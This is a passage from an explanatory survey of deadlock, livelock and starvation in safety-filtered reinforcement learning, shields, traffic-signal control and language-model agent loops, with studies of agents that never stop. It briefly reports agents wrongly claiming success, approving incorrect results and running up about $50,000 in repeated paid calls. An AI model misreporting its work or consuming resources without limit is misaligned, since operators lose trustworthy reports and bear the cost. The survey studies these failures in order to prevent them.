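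Filters can also cause endless loops. Suppose a robot on a grid tries to move forward from cell 5, but its filter blocks the move and sends it back to cell 4. Moving forward to cell 5 is safe, so the policy does that, and the cycle repeats. Mestres and colleagues show that such loops can also occur in continuous systems. With two state variables, a suitable choice of filter parameters rules them out, and every bounded run then ends at the target or at an unwanted resting point.

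### Safety and progress in experiments

Training with a safety filter can keep a policy from learning not to push against obstacles. The filter turns many different proposed actions into the same safe action, so pushing against an obstacle has the same result as proposing the safe action itself. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained a policy with a standard algorithm and a filter, then removed the filter. Without it, the policy collided in 98% of episodes.

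Gadipudi and colleagues' own method trains the policy on the safe actions that the filter allowed. It also trains the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states, where the filter corrects a simple controller. This controller drives towards the goal with a sideways component added to prevent deadlock. The robots no longer need the filter after training.

They compared their method with CBF-RL, which penalises robots for approaching the filter's limits. The table gives results for three robots that must cross an arena with four obstacles. The robots control their acceleration, and no filter is active.

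| Method | What each robot observes | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reach their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadipudi and colleagues | Whole scene | 8.3% | 98.9% |
| Gadipudi and colleagues | Surroundings within 3 m | 0% | 93.4% |
| CBF-RL | Whole scene | 67.3% | 12.4% |
| CBF-RL | Surroundings within 3 m | 44.0% | 11.4% |

CBF-RL reached almost no goals in this scene, even with its filter. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, since every route across a crowded arena passes close to something. With their own method, robots that observe the whole scene sometimes cut through gaps that are too narrow, while those with a limited view wait. Waiting prevented all collisions, but about one robot in 15 did not reach its goal. The filter itself did little better, with 95% of robots reaching their goals in these scenes.

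Emphasizing reward more relative to imitation raised the share of goals reached to as much as 97.9%, still without collisions in this setting. With 16 robots, however, the same change led to more collisions. Showing both effects requires measuring goals reached as well as collisions.

Other studies report standstills directly. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) found deadlock with every barrier-function method tested in a long experiment with several vehicles. In *FORMULA* (2026), learned barriers caused robots to stall in front of an intersection until a separate mechanism resolved the conflict. *Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation* (2024) found that deadlocks in simulated teams became more frequent as the teams grew.

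### Adding a liveness condition

Most repairs detect a standstill and then temporarily change the robots' behaviour. *Reachability Barrier Networks* treats two vehicles as deadlocked if their headings have been similar for one second. The vehicles then turn away from each other for another second, with the filter still active. Two vehicles driving side by side would also trigger this rule.

The 2024 study of large teams treats a robot as deadlocked when its control signal is almost zero. In a maze with 1,024 robots, its method reduced the average number of deadlocks by up to about 92% compared with earlier methods. But a robot that moves back and forth has a large control signal, so this test would miss livelock.

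Other methods act before the robots stop. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) studies doorways and intersections and identifies combinations of speeds at which robots avoid deadlock. Suppose two robots are each 2 metres from a doorway, moving at 1 metre per second. If one halves its speed, it arrives two seconds after the other, and neither has to stop. In simulations with learned policies, these speed adjustments gave success rates of 76% and 96%. The failures were partly due to randomness in the policies.

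*LIVEPOINT* (2025) measures how symmetric an encounter is by the angle between the robots' relative position and relative velocity. If the two vectors are nearly aligned, the robots are on course for a conflict, and one of them changes speed slightly. In *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (2025), one part of the controller learns a cooperative strategy for how the robots should move around each other, and another part carries it out.

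These methods reduce standstills when robots meet, but few come with a proof that every robot eventually arrives. Some papers state this limit, including *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026), whose filter guarantees safety at each control update but not deadlock-free progress.

### Shields

A shield is a safety filter automatically derived from a temporal-logic specification and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proves that its shield always leaves the agent at least one permitted action, so the shield cannot cause a deadlock. But the only permitted action may be to wait, in which case the agent makes no progress.

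Shields that allow some risk have the same problem. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), a parameter δ sets how safe an action must be relative to the safest one. At δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, and at δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions. Suppose a robot has to cross a road, where waiting carries no risk and crossing carries a 2% risk. A shield with δ close to 1 always blocks crossing, so the robot waits forever. According to the paper, a shield can become too restrictive.

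Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, include liveness in the specification. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL in which specifications have the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". Both sides can include conditions that must hold infinitely often, such as GF a. A program computes the winning region, the set of states from which some strategy can meet the guarantees, and the shield blocks every action that could lead out of it.

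This prevents irreversible mistakes but does not make the agent pursue the goal. For example, the shield would let the server with two clients serve only A forever, because it could always serve both later. Georgescu and colleagues state that their shield keeps liveness achievable but does not enforce it.

The winning region also depends on the assumptions. In one example from Georgescu and colleagues, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action meets both guarantees, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined. Their method detects the violation, weakens the assumptions to fit what happened, and computes a new shield. If the guarantees are then impossible to meet, it weakens the guarantees too. An agent can therefore comply with the repaired specification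 while doing less than the owner originally asked for.

### Queues that wait without limit

The same issue can arise at traffic lights when a controller learns from a single reward totaled over all vehicles. Suppose a busy main road crosses a side street where one car is waiting. If the reward counts vehicles that pass the junction, the controller loses reward whenever it stops the main road, as the server does when it turns from A to B. If the reward subtracts each vehicle's delay when the vehicle leaves, the delay of a car that never leaves is never subtracted.

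Penalising the number of waiting vehicles in each second can still leave the lone car waiting forever, even though it adds 1 to the penalty every second. Suppose serving it holds up five cars on the main road for 40 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the total penalty for those five cars is about 165. Delaying service by one second reduces this by 1%, or about 1.65, and adds only 1 for the lone car. The same calculation holds in the next second, so the controller puts it off forever. With a discount factor of 0.999, a one-second delay reduces the penalty for the five cars by only about 0.2, so the controller serves the lone car at once.

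*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) warns that rewards based on queue length can minimise total waiting time while making some vehicles wait intolerably long. It proposes a reward based on how long each vehicle has waited so far, including vehicles that have not yet left. A parameter sets the balance between throughput and fairness.

Suppose such a reward deducts points every second for each waiting car, equal to the number of seconds that car has already waited. Holding up the five cars then adds a total penalty of about 3,100 points, and delaying service to the lone car by one second avoids about 31 of them. Once the lone car has waited 31 seconds, further delay adds more penalty than it avoids, so the best policy serves it. If serving it held up 50 cars instead of five, this would happen after about 314 seconds. The wait is finite in both cases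 because the penalty keeps growing, but its length depends on the traffic. The controller also has to observe how long cars have waited, since it cannot determine when to switch from the number of cars alone.

### Measuring and limiting the longest wait

Average waiting times can hide starvation, so *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) uses two other measures. The first, "maximum starvation", is the longest continuous period in which the average wait on any approach to a junction exceeds 60 seconds. The second is the 99th percentile of waiting times, which only 1% of vehicles exceed.

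Each measure can miss some long waits. If one vehicle in 200 comes from a particular side street, all of that street's vehicles could wait for hours without affecting the 99th percentile. Maximum starvation would detect this, but it could miss a single stuck car on an approach where most cars pass quickly.

An upper limit on each vehicle's wait rules out starvation, and an override rule can enforce the limit by switching the lights when a vehicle's time is nearly up. But the limit has to fit the available capacity. Suppose cars are always waiting in the side street, each green phase for them stops the main road for 20 seconds, and the limit is 120 seconds. The main road then loses about a sixth of its time. If it needs 90% of the time to handle its traffic, its queue will keep growing, and its drivers will eventually wait longer than the limit too. A limit of 200 seconds or more would avoid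 this.

A GF constraint needs no such number, but it has to describe the right event. In their 2014 traffic task, Sadigh and colleagues required each north–south queue to fall to ten vehicles or fewer infinitely often. If ten cars are waiting and no more arrive, the controller can leave them there forever and still satisfy this formula. Requiring each queue to empty infinitely often would guarantee that every car gets through, but the queue on a busy road may never be empty, even when all its cars pass promptly. A more accurate requirement is that every arriving car eventually leaves. If cars leave in order of arrival, the designer can express this as GF(the queue is empty or a car leaves), which still permits any finite wait.

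## Language-model agents that do not stop, 2025 to 2026

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and carries out the actions specified in its output. Such agents now write software, investigate faults and reconcile accounts, and some keep acting without making progress.

### The agent loop

The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. If the model's output contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its agent software, the loop ends when the model produces text of the required type with no tool calls. If the model hands the task to another agent, the loop continues with that agent.

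Anthropic's documentation for its agent software includes an example in which the task is to fix failing tests. In the first turn, the company's model Claude runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads two files, and in the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it reports the result without requesting a tool, so the loop ends.

Termination depends on the form of the last output, so a model that wrongly reports success ends the loop just as a correct one does. What counts as progress depends on the task, and here it would be fewer failing tests. An agent that keeps rerunning the tests without changing the code is in livelock, even though it adds new text in every turn.

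*LifelongAgentBench* (2025), which tests agents on long series of tasks, lists a related failure in which the agent carries out several operations but reaches the task limit without submitting an answer. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) points out that an agent repeating its work gives no failure signal, so its operators see only a timeout or an unexplained standstill.

### What carries over from the formal picture

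A language-model agent fits the general framework of a policy acting in an environment. The state is the text so far plus everything the tools can change, such as files. The language model is the policy, and its next output is the action.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 temporal-logic properties for systems in which one agent delegates work to others. These include liveness requirements that every user request eventually receives a response and that every sub-task the system starts eventually returns a result.

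An apology satisfies the first of these formulas because it counts as a response. OpenAI's documentation shows how to return one, such as "I couldn't finish within the turn limit". To require that the agent does the task, the designer needs a label that is true when the task is done. This label is easy to define for fixing failing tests, but hard to define for "improve this codebase", Anthropic's example of an open-ended request. In practice, developers seldom write the requirement as a formula.

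Searching for repeated states is harder to apply to language-model agents, because the text grows every turn and the complete state never recurs while the program keeps all of it. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and the model can read 200,000 at once, the program must shorten the text after 200 turns or the run fails. Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, and its documentation warns that early instructions may be lost. The run can then continue indefinitely, and the agent may repeat failed attempts that the summary leaves out.

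The growing text also weakens the argument that chance will eventually end a loop. An agent with at least a 1% chance of stopping in every turn stops with probability one, after at most 100 turns on average. But a long record of failed attempts may make the model more likely to continue in the same way. If the chance of stopping in turn n is 1/(n + 1)² (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), half of all runs never stop, although stopping is possible in every turn.

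One way to recover a finite model is to ignore most of the text. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor for agent safety, records only whether certain conditions hold at each step. It counts the transitions between these simplified states and estimates a Markov chain, with a PAC guarantee on the error in the estimated probability. A similar chain could show that an agent keeps returning to "tests failing, file edited". This would not prove livelock, since the agent may be fixing a different error each time. The chain also would not distinguish the third attempt from the three-hundredth, although the model may behave differently after so many failures.

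### Checking the workflow

Many developers fix part of the agent's behaviour in advance by drawing up a graph of steps, some of which call a model while others run a tool or ask a person for approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph from the developer's code and searches it for defects. The paper defines a livelock node as a step that is reachable from the start but has no path to an exit. The software finds these steps by searching forwards from the start and backwards from the exits, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

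LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a help page for the agent software LangGraph, shows the simplest case, in which two steps each lead to the other. If neither step has another exit, the check flags both. Adding an exit that the model may choose removes the warning, but the model may never choose it. Passing the check proves that the agent can always finish, but concluding that it will finish also requires a fairness assumption about the model.

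Xavier and colleagues built 18 workflows to test their software. The software found structural defects, such as dead ends and unreachable exits, in 27% of them, but they chose the examples to exercise the checks, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common such defects are. Their separate language for temporal rules covers only safety properties.

### Infinite agentic loops in published code

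In July 2026, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for loops in real projects. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls or other agent steps without an effective stopping condition. Their program, IAL-Scan, analyses the code without running it:

1. It translates each project into a common format that records model calls, tool calls, stored text, loops and limits. This includes connections that the agent software creates without a visible loop in the code.
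2. It builds a graph from these records and looks for groups of steps that can all lead back to one another.
3. It keeps the groups that an agent can enter and that either cost money or make the stored text grow.
4. It discards a group if some limit covers the whole loop. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, then filters out likely false alarms.

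Hou and colleagues applied this to 6,549 projects with 33 million lines of Python code. The analysis produced 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74. Two reviewers read the code of each and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six had a limit that the program had failed to trace, such as a default of three iterations.

| What keeps the loop going | Confirmed loops | Projects |
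|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Agents talking to each other | 14 | 13 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation or restarting an agent | 5 | 4 |

All 68 arose because the repeated path had no strong limit. In 26 of them, stopping depended on the model's output. For example, in an assistant published by NVIDIA, if the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of retries, and every retry makes the conversation longer.

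A limit can also be in the wrong place. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns, but an outer program restarts it until a second model approves the result. The outer loop can run forever even though each attempt ends. IAL-Scan therefore checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

The reviewers confirmed that the code in 47 projects, 0.7% of those examined, permits an endless loop. This is not the share of agents that get stuck, because the loop may never occur if the model usually gives a usable answer. The program also misses some loops. Hou and colleagues found seven more by checking alerts from two other methods based on language models, and two repeat runs of the filtering step recovered only 64 and 60 of the 68.

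More importantly, the study excludes failures to make progress that are not visible in the code. For example, it does not cover an agent with a limit of 1,000 turns that repeats the same useless search 1,000 times. The study measured the absence of a reliable limit, which makes endless livelock possible but is not itself livelock.

### Repeated tool calls

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, studied recorded runs of agents that had to find the causes of faults in computer systems. About 12% of the tool calls by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, repeated earlier calls. In the vast majority of these repetitions, the agent was retrying a failed call without correcting it. Jha and colleagues found no case in which repetition was productive, such as fetching the same data again because new evidence had changed the question.

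However, repetition alone is a poor test for livelock. In the same study, more than half of Gemini 3 Flash's runs contained repeated steps, whether they succeeded or failed. Approving an incorrect result distinguished the two groups much better, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The runs were also finite, so they show wasted steps but not that an agent would have continued forever.

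In Jha and colleagues' own system, ordinary software controls the loop instead of the model. The software chooses which component to examine next, and the model only judges whether that component is a cause, a symptom or healthy. New evidence can change a judgement, which makes the software re-examine neighbouring components, so two judgements could keep overturning each other. If a judgement changes too often, the software permanently marks it as undecided. This limit guarantees that the investigation ends, but if it ends without a diagnosis, the system offers its best guess.

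There is less evidence about models newer than those in that study. In *Looping behaviour*, a 2026 thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user of Claude Opus 4.6 reports an agent stuck in a loop. A reply calls this a known issue, especially when the text is long or the agent is editing large files. One user's report cannot show how often this happens.

Automatic loop detection can also be wrong. In another Cursor thread, *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user complains that the editor stopped a run that was not looping. A reply offered advice meant to keep the detector from mistaking a long sequence of identical bits for a loop. Comparing text alone does not show whether the task requires the repetition.

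### Agents that wait for each other

Agents that would each finish a task alone may fail to finish it together. Allegrini and colleagues describe circular delegation, in which agent A passes a task to agent B and B passes it back. They list this with deadlock, but if the agents keep passing the task on, it is livelock, because both are still acting.

*DPBench* (2026) tests for deadlock by putting language models in the dining-philosophers problem. In its classic form, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up and hold the fork on their left, nobody can eat. Letting the models exchange messages did not resolve the deadlocks and could make them more frequent.

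Communication may not help identical agents, for the same reason that two identical robots can block each other in a corridor. If all the agents announce at once that they will take the left fork, they learn of the conflict at the same time and may all switch to the right. A standard solution is to number the forks and have each agent pick up its lower-numbered fork first, which prevents circular waiting.

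The philosophers would instead be in livelock if they all kept putting their forks down after a while and trying again at the same moment. A test that counts only standstills would miss this. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024) reported livelock as the main failure in an earlier experiment where language models steered agents across a grid. The models, now several generations old, obeyed the rules of movement, but in 77% of the failures the agents began to oscillate in one area of the map.

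### Caps on turns and cost

The usual remedy is to stop the agent after a fixed number of turns or a fixed amount of spending. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays an incident that shows why, from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An agent at a financial company met a corrupted value in a ledger, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the error and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. At roughly $3.30 per call, a cap of 100 calls would have limited the bill to about $330, but the ledger would still have contained the corrupted value.

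A cap on turns, like an override rule with a deadline, replaces a liveness requirement with a safety property. The requirement that "the agent eventually completes the task" becomes "the agent never takes more than n turns". The agent is then certain to stop, whether or not it has done anything useful. A plain cap counts every turn, unlike a rule that counts only steps without progress.

A cap on turns can stop an agent that would have succeeded. If an agent has a 5% chance of finishing on each turn, a cap of 50 turns cuts off about 8% of runs and a cap of 100 cuts off about 0.6%, all of which would eventually have finished. A higher cap lets more of these runs finish, but it also lets a stuck agent run longer. LangChain notes that complex workflows may reach its default limit without being in an endless loop, and suggests raising the limit for them.

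An agent that reaches its turn cap may already have finished the task. In Anthropic's example, a cap of three turns would let Claude fix the bug and see all the tests pass, but the run would end with an error because the final report needs a fourth turn. With a cap of two, the run would end with the same error before Claude had edited anything. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that the agent appeared to have done some of the work, but the user could not retrieve its output after the cap had stopped it.

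In Anthropic's software, a message still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit starts a new turn with a fresh count, so a steady supply of messages can keep the agent running. The spending total carries over between messages and includes spending by any agents that the first one starts. But the software can count the cost of a model response only after receiving it, so spending can exceed the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever the other agents spend before they stop.
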